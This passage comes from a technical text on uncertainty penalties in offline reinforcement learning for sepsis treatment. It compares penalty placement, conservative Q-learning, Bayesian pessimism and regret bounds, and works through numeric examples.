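After discounting, the earlier treatment appears to be worth 9.6, although its true value is 5.9. A final-choice penalty with $\lambda = 2$ lowers the estimate only to 7.6. Subtracting two standard deviations from every action's estimated value before taking the maximum lowers it to a little over 6.

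Learning the value of the clinician policy avoids this maximum altogether. Brandfonbrener and colleagues allow for this in their method, deep-SPIBB, which limits how far the new policy $\pi$ may depart from the estimated clinician policy $\hat\beta$:

$$\sum_a u(s,a)\,\bigl|\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\beta(a \mid s)\bigr| \le \epsilon$$

The policy uses up the limit faster when it shifts towards uncertain actions. If doctors always gave B and the uncertainties were 4 for A and 1.5 for B, a limit of 1.1 would allow the policy to choose A 20% of the time. The method has separate limits for training and for the final choice. With a training limit of zero, it learns the value of taking each action and then returning to the doctors' usual care, and the designer can then change the final limit without retraining. These values don't include the benefit of changing several decisions in a row.

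### Penalising inside the Bellman target

The alternative is to subtract the penalty from the next action's value when calculating the training target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'}\bigl[Q(s',a') - \lambda\,u(s',a')\bigr]$$

If the records contain few examples of any good option in the next state, the value of the current action falls too, even if doctors have chosen it thousands of times. Repeated training carries the reduction back to earlier decisions, so the policy tends to avoid treatments that lead to poorly known states. The Q-values also include later penalties, which removes the inconsistency of penalising only after training. But $\lambda$ is now part of every Q-value, so changing it means retraining.

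One way around this is to train several policies in advance. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents HiP3, which learns policies with different levels of caution and chooses among them according to the state. But HiP3 makes these choices during a later phase of trial-and-error learning, which is hard to justify with patients.

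Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed PBRL, the ensemble method whose benchmark scores appeared in the comparison with dropout. Each network $k$ has its own target:

$$y_k = r + \gamma\,\bigl[Q_k(s',a') - \beta_{\text{in}}\,\sigma(s',a')\bigr]$$

The next action $a'$ comes from the current policy, so it can be one that doctors never took. $\beta_{\text{in}}$ corresponds to $\lambda$. Bai and colleagues also considered subtracting the uncertainty of the recorded action from its reward. They decided against it because recorded actions lie where data are plentiful, so the penalty would usually be very small.

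They found that this penalty alone did not control the values of unsupported actions. PBRL therefore also trains on artificial actions, like the multi-task data-sharing method described earlier. The current policy proposes them in recorded states, and each gets a penalised version of the network's own value as its target:

$$y_k^{\text{ood}} = \max\bigl\{0,\; Q_k(s,a) - \beta_{\text{ood}}\,\sigma(s,a)\bigr\}$$

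The weight $\beta_{\text{ood}}$ starts high and falls as the estimates improve. Bai and colleagues added the floor at zero to stabilise early training, but it would cause problems on a ±15 scale. If the best recorded treatment for a very sick patient had a Q-value of −6, the floor would keep an unsupported treatment's value at 0 or above, which is higher than the value of the recorded treatment. A designer would have to shift the rewards or remove the floor.

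Penalising the reward makes more sense in model-based methods, which learn a simulator from the records and use it to generate imagined steps that can include rare actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual penalised reward as $\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ is the simulator's uncertainty. Murphy describes this as the approach used in MOPO. Another method, MOReL, instead moves the imagined patient to a permanent low-reward state when the uncertainty is large enough.

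Researchers do not agree on what $u$ measures in these methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as disagreement between models about what the data leave unknown. HiP3 uses the largest standard deviation that any one model predicts for the next state, which can include natural variation between patients. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which proposes doing without such penalties, notes that researchers have interpreted them as reflecting aleatoric uncertainty (natural variation), epistemic uncertainty (what the data leave unknown) or both. If $u$ includes aleatoric uncertainty, the penalty counts against drugs with variable results.

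### How small penalties add up

A penalty inside the target applies again at every step. If it is always 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total over an unlimited horizon is

$$0.1 + 0.1(0.99) + 0.1(0.99)^2 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1-0.99} = 10$$

On a ±15 scale, a total penalty of 10 points is equivalent to a difference of 33 percentage points in survival. Hospital stays are finite, so the actual total is smaller. Over a three-day stay, it is about 1.7 points with four-hour steps and just over 5 points with hourly steps. Moving from four-hour to hourly decisions can therefore triple the penalty's effect even if $\lambda$ stays the same.

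The penalty can change how the options rank because longer stays accumulate more of it. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 per hour and a patient has a 10% chance of surviving after 72 more hours of treatment. The discounted value of continuing treatment is −5.9, and the accumulated penalty of 10.3 lowers it to −16.2. Immediate death scores −15, so the penalised values rank it above three more days of treatment.

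The penalty can build up much faster when it is the standard deviation of the Q-values. The standard deviation of an ensemble with separate targets already includes disagreement about later steps, so subtracting it at every step counts the same disagreement repeatedly. In *pessimistic value iteration*, the theoretical method that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes, each penalty covers the uncertainty of one estimated Bellman step, so it makes sense to add the penalties up. Even then, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the possible loss of benefit only by twice the penalties' discounted total along the best policy's path.

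Suppose five models disagree only about the last of 18 decisions, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and only one sequence of states leads to it. By the first decision, discounting has reduced the disagreement to 3.4. A final-choice penalty with $\lambda = 1$ subtracts 3.4 once. A training penalty with the same $\lambda$ effectively subtracts it 17 times, for a total of 57 points, which is nearly twice the 30-point difference between survival and death. Real patients can reach many states, and averaging over them reduces this total when the disagreements are unrelated. Even so, a weight that works in the final choice may be far too heavy in training. Training all the models on one shared target would stop the repeated subtraction, but Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that it can turn the penalty into a bonus.

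### Conservative Q-learning

*Conservative Q-learning* is a common alternative that doesn't estimate uncertainty explicitly. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a term to the usual training loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\beta}\,Q(s,a)\Bigr] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\bigr]$$

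The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the highest Q-values in each state. The next term raises the Q-values of actions that doctors took, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of both effects. The last part pulls each recorded action's Q-value towards the unpenalised target $y$.

In a table of states, with the targets held fixed, the Q-values settle at

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

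where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is $e^{Q(s,a)}$ divided by the sum of that quantity over all actions. Suppose the targets are 10 for A and 9 for B, doctors gave A to 5% of patients and B to the rest, and $\alpha = 1$. A falls to about 7.6 and B rises to about 9.1, so B comes out ahead. The rise in B's value shows that individual Q-values can still be too high. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee, which requires a large enough $\alpha$, covers the policy's expected value instead.

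Brandfonbrener and colleagues interpret the bracket in this formula as an implicit uncertainty, although a neural network may not follow the formula exactly. The bracket depends on how often doctors chose an action relative to the others, not on how many records there are. If the targets are the same, a treatment that 500 of 10,000 patients received gets the same reduction as one that 1 of 20 patients received. The members of an ensemble should disagree much less about the treatment with 500 records. The $\alpha$ that the guarantee requires in theory falls as data accumulate, but the same $\alpha$ applies to every state, however many records it has.

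Conservative Q-learning can lower the estimated value of an unsupported dose even if every network in an ensemble would agree on the same wrong estimate. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, preferred this approach because subtracted penalties are highly sensitive to the quality of the uncertainty estimate and a good penalty weight is hard to find. They added a second term to lower the values of unfamiliar states, since the original term compares only actions within recorded states. Bai and colleagues object that conservative Q-learning also discourages actions close to the recorded ones, such as a dose between two common doses, even though a model may be able to estimate their values well.

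Conservative Q-learning needs only one Q-network and a few extra lines of code, but it gives clinicians no uncertainty estimate, and changing $\alpha$ requires retraining. It can also underestimate values. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to correct this by using targets that span several recorded steps instead of one, which brings the estimates closer to the value of the policy that produced the data. They report consistently higher scores than earlier single-step methods on the D4RL robot tasks.

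## How the penalty weight changes the chosen treatment

If the penalty affects only the final choice, varying λ does not change any treatment's mean or uncertainty. Each treatment's penalised score equals its mean when λ is zero and falls linearly with λ at a rate equal to its uncertainty, so the scores of the most uncertain treatments fall fastest.

Suppose treatment 1 has both the higher mean and the higher uncertainty. It outscores treatment 2 as long as

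$$\mu_1 - \lambda u_1 > \mu_2 - \lambda u_2$$

Collecting the terms in λ gives the switching point, above which the system recommends treatment 2 instead:

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{u_1 - u_2}$$

In the ensemble example, treatments A and B had means of 10 and 9 and standard deviations of 4 and 1.5, so the recommendation changes from A to B at a penalty weight of 1/2.5 = 0.4. If we add a treatment C with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the recommendation changes from B to C at a weight of 2/1 = 2. On the ±15 scale, the three means correspond to survival rates of about 83%, 80% and 73%.

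| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 7 | A |
| 0.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.8 | A or B |
| 1 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | B |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | B or C |
| 3 | −2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | C |

The lines for A and C also cross, at λ = 0.86, but B is more than a point above both there, so the chosen treatment does not change.

The weight sets how much estimated benefit the system will give up to remove one point of uncertainty. Moving from A to B lowers estimated value by one point, or 3.3 percentage points of survival, and lowers the standard deviation by 2.5 points. Moving from B to C lowers estimated value by two more points and the standard deviation by only one. This second move gives up five times as much value per point of standard deviation removed, so it needs a weight five times as large. Whether patients actually lose this value depends on how wrong the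 estimates were.

Noise in the standard deviations also shifts the switching points. With five models, the estimated standard deviation for A could easily fall anywhere from 1.7 to 6.2. If nothing else changes, the switch from A to B happens at λ = 5 when the estimate is 1.7, and at λ = 0.2 when it is 6.2. Two hospitals that both use λ = 1 could therefore get different recommendations from the same records.

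### A treatment that no weight selects

A fourth treatment, D, has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.4. No other treatment is better on both measures, since A and B are more uncertain and C has a lower mean. Yet the system never recommends D, because D scores higher than B only when λ exceeds 1/0.1 = 10, and higher than C only when λ is below 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1.

On a graph of the scores against λ, the system recommends whichever treatment has the highest line. The highest segments form the *upper envelope*, which follows A's line up to λ = 0.4, B's up to λ = 2 and C's after that. Each segment is flatter than the one before, so the envelope is convex. D's line is below the envelope at every λ, so the system never recommends D.

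A weighted average of the scores of B and C proves this:

$$0.9\,(9 - 1.5\lambda) + 0.1\,(7 - 0.5\lambda) = 8.8 - 1.4\lambda$$

D scores 8 − 1.4λ, which is 0.8 below an average of B's and C's scores at every λ. The higher of those two scores is at least as large as their average, so B or C always outscores D by at least 0.8. For the system to recommend D at some λ, D would need a mean above 8.8 or a standard deviation below 1.

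Leaving D out is reasonable if λ describes the trade that the hospital wants to make, because D's mean is a full point lower than B's and its standard deviation is only 0.1 lower. But other cautious rules do select D, such as choosing the highest mean among treatments with a standard deviation of at most 1.45. The penalised score would also select D for λ between 0.77 and 1.1 if B were unavailable, for example because the patient is allergic to it.

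### What a heavier weight does

With fixed means and uncertainties, raising λ can never lead to a more uncertain treatment or to one with a higher mean. Suppose the system recommends treatment $a$ at weight $\lambda$ and treatment $b$ at a larger weight $\lambda'$. Each was the best at its own weight, so

$$\mu_a - \lambda u_a \ge \mu_b - \lambda u_b \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_b - \lambda' u_b \ge \mu_a - \lambda' u_a$$

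Adding the two inequalities cancels the means and leaves

$$(\lambda' - \lambda)(u_a - u_b) \ge 0$$

Since $\lambda'$ is larger than $\lambda$, $b$ can't be more uncertain than $a$. The first inequality then gives $\mu_a - \mu_b \ge \lambda(u_a - u_b) \ge 0$, so $b$ can't have the higher mean either.

With 25 actions, the recommendation can therefore change at most 24 times as λ rises from zero. A display could calculate all of a patient's switching points in advance and show how close the current weight is to the nearest one. None of this holds when the penalty is inside the Bellman target, because retraining with a different λ changes the Q-values and therefore the lines themselves.

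At a large enough λ, the system recommends the least uncertain treatment, however bad it is. Suppose doctors have extensive records of a treatment after which only 30% of patients survive, so its mean is −6 and its standard deviation is 0.1. It overtakes C, which has an estimated survival rate of 73%, when λ passes 13/0.4 = 32.5. Nobody is likely to choose that weight for a final-choice penalty, but a penalty inside the training target can accumulate to that level. In the earlier example, where the penalty is subtracted 17 times, λ = 2 would be enough.

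When uncertainty is measured by counting how often doctors gave each treatment in a given state, the least uncertain treatment is the most common one, so a very heavy penalty makes the system imitate common practice. A very heavy penalty on ensemble disagreement does not guarantee this, because the networks may make similar predictions for a treatment that doctors seldom gave.

### An adjustable weight in a sepsis system

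Nanayakkara and colleagues built a sepsis system with a final-choice penalty and let the user set its weight. They trained the system on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Every hour, the system describes the patient with 41 numbers. Most are ordinary measurements, but some are estimates of quantities the monitors don't measure, such as the resistance of the arteries, which a network infers from blood pressure and heart rate using a simple model of the circulation. The system chooses among nine actions, which combine three levels of fluid (none, lower or higher) with the same three levels of vasopressor. The higher levels begin at 500 mL of fluid in the hour and 0.15 µg of vasopressor per kg per minute.

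The Q-networks are *distributional*. For each action, a network outputs a probability for each of 51 possible totals of future reward, and the mean of that distribution is the Q-value. To measure epistemic uncertainty, Nanayakkara and colleagues drew 25 bootstrap samples, each much smaller than the full training set, and trained a network on each. They then compared each network's distribution for an action, $\theta_k$, with the ensemble's distribution, $\bar\theta$:

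$$u(s,a) \approx \frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\theta_k(s,a)\,\|\,\bar\theta(s,a)\bigr)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The system ranks the actions by a *preference score*:

$$P(s,a) = \beta\,\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\tilde Q^{*}(s,a)\bigr) + (1-\beta)\,G(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The softmax turns the nine Q-values into positive numbers that add up to 1, with the highest Q-value getting the largest number. $G(s,a)$ is the clinician policy estimated by a separate network that predicts what doctors would do. When λ = 0, the system recommends the action with the highest Q-value if β = 1 and copies the doctors if β = 0.

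The score is still linear in λ, so the switching-point formula applies with the sum of the first two terms in place of the mean. But the Q-value of the recommended action no longer has to fall as λ rises. If doctors favour an action with a modest Q-value and high uncertainty, a heavier penalty can replace it with a less uncertain action that has a higher Q-value.

Because of the softmax, the balance between the networks and the doctors varies by patient. In an invented case with β = 0.8, one of the nine actions has a Q-value 0.1 above the other eight, which adds only 0.009 to its score relative to theirs. If doctors choose one of the other actions 80% of the time and the highest-valued one 5%, the clinician term favours the doctors' usual choice by 0.15, so the system recommends that. If the lead in Q-value is 3 instead, it adds 0.54, which is enough for the system to recommend the highest-valued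 action.

Nanayakkara and colleagues followed two patients hour by hour. In the patient who died, the Q-values of the nine actions were close together at first. As the patient deteriorated, the Q-values spread apart and became clearly higher for actions that included a vasopressor, and the ensemble's uncertainty increased. The survivor's Q-values dipped about 25 hours after admission, when organ failure worsened and blood pressure fell. At that point, giving no treatment had a considerably lower Q-value than any treatment. Once the patient improved, the Q-values rose and became similar again. Uncertainty was much lower throughout than in the patient who died.

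The recommendations for both patients changed with β and λ. Those for the patient who died changed relatively little from hour to hour, because patients who die tend to remain in critical states for long stretches. The survivor's treatment changed more often. Two patients are too few to estimate how often the settings change the recommendation.

Nanayakkara and colleagues wanted the system to be able to choose the less uncertain action when two Q-values are very close. But the score doesn't limit the penalty's effect to these cases, because a large enough λ can outweigh any difference in Q-value.

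### What the divergence measures

The Kullback–Leibler divergence also depends on the predicted chance of survival, not just on how far apart the networks' Q-values are. Suppose that survival and death are the only outcomes. If one network predicts 60% survival and the ensemble predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.020. If the network predicts 20% and the ensemble 10%, the divergence is 0.044. The penalty more than doubles, although the predictions still differ by ten percentage points.

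Part of the rise in uncertainty before death may therefore come from the choice of measure. That choice can't explain all of the pattern, because survivors' measured uncertainty fell as discharge approached, even though their outcomes also became more certain.

A heavier penalty would not necessarily bring this model's recommendations closer to usual practice. Vasopressor actions had lower average uncertainty, so raising λ would tend to favour them. The system already recommended vasopressors consistently in the hours before death, whereas doctors gave them in about 40% of the states of patients who died, and much less often in the last ten hours. The data leave out families' decisions to stop treatment, which may explain part of that difference. Nanayakkara and colleagues also tried recommending a vasopressor only when a set share of the 25 networks agreed on it, and found similar results.

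### The same weight in stable and critical patients

Nanayakkara and colleagues attribute the small value gaps in stable patients to decisions being made hourly. Q-values are calculated as if the best action follows in every later hour, so a poor choice now lowers the Q-value only slightly if treatment in the next hour can correct it. In a critical patient, an hour without the right treatment can do irreversible harm.

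As a patient deteriorates, the gaps in value between treatments and the uncertainties both grow. The penalty weight at which the chosen treatment changes depends on the gap in value divided by the gap in uncertainty, so an increase in uncertainty that all treatments share cancels out.

In an invented example, a stable patient's two best options have Q-values of 12.0 and 11.9 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3. The recommendation switches to the second option when the penalty weight λ exceeds 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. For a critical patient with Q-values of 2 and −1 and standard deviations of 5 and 3, it switches at 3/2 = 1.5. With λ = 1, the stable patient therefore gets the less uncertain option, whose Q-value is 0.1 lower, and the critical patient gets the more uncertain one. The pattern reverses if the critical patient's Q-values are 2 and 1 and the standard deviations are 6 and 2. The switch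 then comes at λ = 0.25, so with λ = 0.4 only the critical patient gets the less uncertain option.

A designer could set a separate λ for each level of severity, but the sickest patients, for whom the choice of λ matters most, have the fewest records to base it on.

### Setting the weight by a confidence level

One way to choose λ is to pick a confidence level. If the errors in a Q-value follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the true value has a 90% chance of lying above $\mu - 1.28\sigma$ (λ = 1.28) and a 95% chance of lying above $\mu - 1.64\sigma$ (λ = 1.64). Both levels lead to B in the example, as does any other between about 66% and 97.7%.

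These limits hold for one treatment at a time, but the theoretical case for pessimism requires them to hold for all treatments together. A simple way to ensure this is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the treatments. For the four treatments in the example, this raises λ to 2.24, which changes the recommendation from B to C. Covering all 25 doses in each of 750 patient states raises λ to about 4.6.

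A confidence level is meaningful only if the standard deviations are calibrated. If all the models share an error, the whole curve shifts, and a 95% limit can miss the true value far more than 5% of the time. A confidence level also doesn't determine how much survival is worth giving up for greater certainty.

Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, show how easily a hand-set constant returns even when the designer starts from a confidence level. (A dynamic treatment regime is the statisticians' name for a policy that adapts treatment to the patient's progress.) They examined a version of pessimistic value iteration that Jin, Yang and Wang published in 2021. For a linear model with $p$ features, its penalty is

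$$\Gamma(s,a) = c\,p\,\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi}\;\sqrt{\log(2pn/\xi)}$$

The vector $\phi$ describes the patient and the treatment, the matrix $\Lambda$ summarises the $n$ recorded cases, and $\xi$ is the permitted chance of error. The first square root shrinks as similar cases accumulate. With ten features and 3,000 cases, lowering the confidence level from 95% to 90% reduces the penalty by only 2.5%. The designer must also choose the constant $c$, which can multiply the penalty by ten.

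The formula doesn't account for how much outcomes vary between patients. If that variation falls to a tenth, the same $c$ subtracts ten times as many standard errors. Zhou and colleagues tested values of $c$ from 0 to 10 in a small simulation with two treatments, while also varying the noise and how thoroughly the recorded policy covered each treatment. The results depended heavily on $c$. The penalty gave too little protection when $c$ was too small and one treatment was rare, while too large a value penalised treatments that the data covered well.

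### Replacing the weight with a Bayesian model

Zhou and colleagues propose pessimism-based Bayesian learning, which takes a confidence level instead of a separate penalty weight. The method fits a Bayesian model that predicts the reward from the patient's state and the treatment, and it approximates the posterior over the model's parameters with a multivariate normal distribution.

The algorithm then draws 10,000 sets of parameters from the posterior and discards those outside the region holding 90% or 95% of the probability. For each treatment, it finds the lowest value that any remaining set predicts. It recommends the treatment with the highest of these lowest values.

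When there are several decisions, the algorithm works backwards from the last, using the best lower limit at each decision as the training target for the one before it. The penalty is therefore part of the Bellman target, so caution accumulates over the stay. In the theory, the overall 5% chance of error is divided among the decisions, which leaves about 0.3% for each of 18 four-hour steps.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the lower limits hold for all states and treatments at once. The policy's *regret*, the expected benefit it loses compared with the best policy, is then at most the average gap between the true value of the best treatment and its lower limit. Errors about the other treatments don't affect this bound. For a linear model, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many records. The proof assumes that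 the chosen type of model can represent the truth exactly. For several decisions, it also assumes independent data for each one, so a researcher with a single set of patient histories would have to split it up.

A weight still exists in this method, but the design of the model determines it. For a linear model, the lowest value inside the region equals the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations:

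$$\hat f_L(s,a) = \mu(s,a) - \sqrt{\chi^2_{1-\alpha}(p)}\;\sigma(s,a)$$

The square root, which contains a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom, acts as the penalty weight λ. At 95% confidence, it is 2.8 for three parameters and 11.2 for a hundred. With a hundred parameters, lowering the confidence level to 90% only reduces it to 10.9. The designer no longer tunes λ directly, but adding parameters to the model raises λ and makes the system more cautious.

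For a neural network, the number of draws matters more. Zhou and colleagues used two layers of 16 units, or about 400 parameters in one of their simulations. If the network's output varied linearly with its parameters, the exact limit would lie about 21 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest of 10,000 random draws is typically just under 4 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 1,000 is just over 3. The system therefore behaves much like a penalised score with λ of about 4, well short of the theoretical limit. This could explain why the results changed little when Zhou and colleagues varied the confidence level and the number of draws.

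### How the Bayesian method performed

In the main simulations, Zhou and colleagues used between 500 and 3,000 records and repeated each experiment 50 times. When some treatments were rare in the records, both the Bayesian method and the version with the hand-set constant $c$ beat unpenalised Q-learning. When the records covered both treatments well and there was only one decision, the hand-set penalty was too heavy and lost a good deal of benefit, while the Bayesian method did about as well as unpenalised Q-learning.

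With two decisions, the Bayesian neural network beat the older method in every setting. The older method used a linear model that probably didn't fit the problem, so this comparison is weak evidence of which way of setting the penalty is better.

The paper is also inconsistent about how the simulated doctors behaved. According to the main text, doctors in the setting with the poorest coverage rarely chose the worse treatment, but the formula in the appendix gives them only a 5% probability of choosing the better one. The main text's version is easier to reconcile with the results, because a penalty on rare treatments should help when the rare treatment is the worse one.

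Zhou and colleagues then applied the method to MIMIC-III, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was the negative of the SOFA score, so the policy aimed to reduce organ failure rather than directly improve survival. It covered only one or two decisions. Doctors mostly gave no vasopressor and a range of fluid doses. The learned policy also gave no vasopressor, but it tended to give either no fluid or the highest dose. Zhou and colleagues call this consistent with the doctors' practice to some extent, which is fair for the vasopressor but less so for the fluid.

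The researchers used *importance sampling* to estimate the reward each policy would have earned. This method gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment matches the policy's recommendations. The Bayesian method had a higher estimated reward than unpenalised Q-learning and conservative Q-learning. However, the researchers ran conservative Q-learning with the software's default settings, so its level of pessimism may not have suited these data.

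### Choosing the weight by estimated performance

A designer could also use such estimates to choose λ. Off-policy evaluation means estimating from recorded data how a policy that nobody used would have performed. The designer tries several weights, estimates the value of each resulting policy on patients held out from training, and keeps the weight with the best estimate. This method doesn't assume a bell curve or require calibrated uncertainty, because λ can compensate for errors in the overall scale of the uncertainty estimates.

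It assumes that the evaluation ranks the policies correctly. Nanayakkara and colleagues doubt this for sepsis and describe how a plainly harmful policy could score well. If a policy never treats critically ill patients, whom doctors nearly always treat, importance sampling gives those patients' histories a weight close to zero. Most of the deaths are among these patients, so the negative rewards for those deaths barely count in the policy's score.

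Picking the highest of several noisy estimates adds bias. If five weights produce equally good policies, and each estimate has an independent standard error of one point, the chosen policy will look about 1.2 points better than it is, or almost 4 percentage points of survival. The real bias would be smaller because the policies share patients, but it may still favour less cautious policies. Policies with a low λ tend to depart further from what doctors did, so fewer patients match them, and their noisier estimates are more likely to come out highest by chance. Testing the chosen policy on a separate group of patients can correct its inflated estimate but not a bad choice of weight.

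### Letting clinicians choose

Nanayakkara and colleagues let the end user set both λ and β according to clinical knowledge and confidence in the system. How to weigh expected survival against uncertainty is partly a value judgement, so there is a good case for leaving it to the people responsible for the patient.

But λ is hard to choose directly, particularly when the score subtracts a divergence from a mixture of a softmax and a probability. A hospital could instead infer λ by asking clinicians to compare treatments in familiar units. On the ±15 scale, A has an estimated survival of 83% (standard deviation 13 percentage points), B has 80% (5 points) and C has 73% (just under 2 points). A clinician who prefers B to A has a λ above 0.4, and one who also prefers B to C has a λ below 2. More comparisons would narrow the range.

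This works only if the clinician can trust the displayed uncertainties. It also doesn't settle whose answers should set the weight, since two doctors with different weights could get different recommendations for the same patient on consecutive shifts. Finally, a clinician might choose D from the four treatments, at 77% with a standard deviation just under 5, for a sound reason such as a firm limit on acceptable uncertainty, but no value of λ could reproduce that choice.

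## When a penalty protects expected benefit and when it costs some

A designer might subtract an uncertainty penalty for two reasons. The first is to correct the estimates before the system compares them, because the highest of several estimates is usually too high. This correction can raise expected benefit. The second is to reduce risk, which the designer may consider worth a deliberate loss of expected benefit.

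### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose all treatments are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of 9 exceeds the true value by about 1.49 standard deviations on average, and the highest of 25 by about 1.97. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, call this the optimizer's curse, crediting the name to Smith and Winkler. The bias is smaller if the errors are correlated, and if every estimate is wrong by the same amount, the errors don't change which treatment ranks highest.

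Patients lose nothing in this example because every treatment is equally good and only the forecast is wrong, but they do lose when the uncertain treatments are also worse. Suppose the records determine the value of one common treatment almost exactly, at 6 points, while the errors for rare treatments have a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the average loss, compared with the best choice, in two situations.

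| True values of the rare treatments | Loss at λ = 0 | Loss at λ = 1 | Loss at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 rare treatments, each worth 4 | 1.97 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| One rare treatment, worth 8 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.68 |

With 24 inferior treatments, at least one has an estimate above 6 in 98% of datasets, so an unpenalised system nearly always makes the wrong choice. A penalty of two standard deviations reduces the rate of wrong choices to 3%. When a single rare treatment really is better, the same penalty makes the system miss it 84% of the time. Whether the penalty protects patients therefore depends on how good rare treatments tend to be.

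Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks resemble the first situation, since bad policies far outnumber good ones and the data leave most policies uncertain. They also prove that, to choose well, a system needs only one good option that it does not badly underestimate, but it must not badly overestimate any option, because a single overestimate can lead it to choose a bad one. In a hospital, their argument is plausible for treatments that doctors avoid because they expect harm, but weaker for treatments that are rare because they are new or expensive.

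### A guarantee for one decision

Suppose that every treatment's true value $Q(a)$ lies within $\lambda u(a)$ of its estimate $\mu(a)$. Let $a_{\text{best}}$ be the treatment with the highest true value and $\hat a$ the one with the highest penalised score. Then

$$Q(\hat a) \;\ge\; \mu(\hat a) - \lambda u(\hat a) \;\ge\; \mu(a_{\text{best}}) - \lambda u(a_{\text{best}}) \;\ge\; Q(a_{\text{best}}) - 2\lambda u(a_{\text{best}})$$

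The first step holds because the estimate for $\hat a$ can be too high by at most $\lambda u(\hat a)$. The second holds because $\hat a$ has the highest penalised score, and the third because the estimate for the best treatment can be too low by at most $\lambda u(a_{\text{best}})$. The penalised choice's expected benefit is therefore at most $2\lambda u(a_{\text{best}})$ below the best treatment's, however uncertain the other treatments are.

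If the system instead chooses the treatment with the highest mean, $\tilde a$, the same reasoning gives

$$Q(a_{\text{best}}) - Q(\tilde a) \;\le\; \lambda u(a_{\text{best}}) + \lambda u(\tilde a)$$

The limit on the unpenalised choice's loss includes the uncertainty of the chosen treatment, which is often large because uncertain treatments are more likely to have extreme estimates. Suppose λ = 2 and the uncertainty is 0.2 for common treatments and 2 for rare ones. If the best treatment is common, the penalised choice loses at most 0.8 points, while the unpenalised choice can lose up to 4.4. If the best treatment is rare, the limit for the penalised choice rises to 8 points, or 27 percentage points of survival, which is too high to be useful.

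*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that the argument still works with any other treatment in place of the best one. The penalised choice is therefore at most 0.8 points worse than the best of the common treatments, even when a rare one is better.

Buckman and colleagues derive a similar limit for whole policies, with a degree of pessimism $\alpha$ between 0 (none) and 1 (full). For any policy $\pi$ chosen as a comparison,

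$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \text{shortfall of } \pi \;+\; (1+\alpha)\,U_{\pi} \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,U_{\max}$$

The shortfall is how much worse $\pi$ is than the best policy, $U_{\pi}$ is the uncertainty of its value, and $U_{\max}$ is the largest uncertainty of any policy. Full pessimism ($\alpha = 1$) removes $U_{\max}$ but doubles the weight on $U_{\pi}$. Buckman and colleagues say that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the extremes. That can't follow from the worst-case limit, which never gets worse as $\alpha$ rises to 1, because $U_{\pi}$ can't exceed $U_{\max}$. The case for partial pessimism has to come from how policies typically perform.

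### Several decisions in a row

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses pessimistic value iteration to extend the guarantee to a sequence of decisions. Like the method of Zhou and colleagues, the algorithm works backwards from the last decision. At each step $h$, it subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from every treatment's estimated reward plus next-state value, keeps the result within the range of possible totals, and selects the treatment with the highest result.

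The penalties must be valid bounds. With a stated probability, such as 95%, each estimate of reward plus next-state value must be within $\Gamma_h$ of the truth for every state, treatment and step at once. If so, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$V^{*}(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\bigl[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr]$$

Here $V$ is the expected total reward from the first state, $H$ is the number of decisions, and the average is over the states and treatments that the best policy $\pi^{*}$ would produce. If the penalty is 0.1 points at each of 18 decisions on the path of $\pi^{*}$, the policy loses at most 3.6 points. If one of those decisions involves a rare treatment with a penalty of 4, the limit rises to 11.4.

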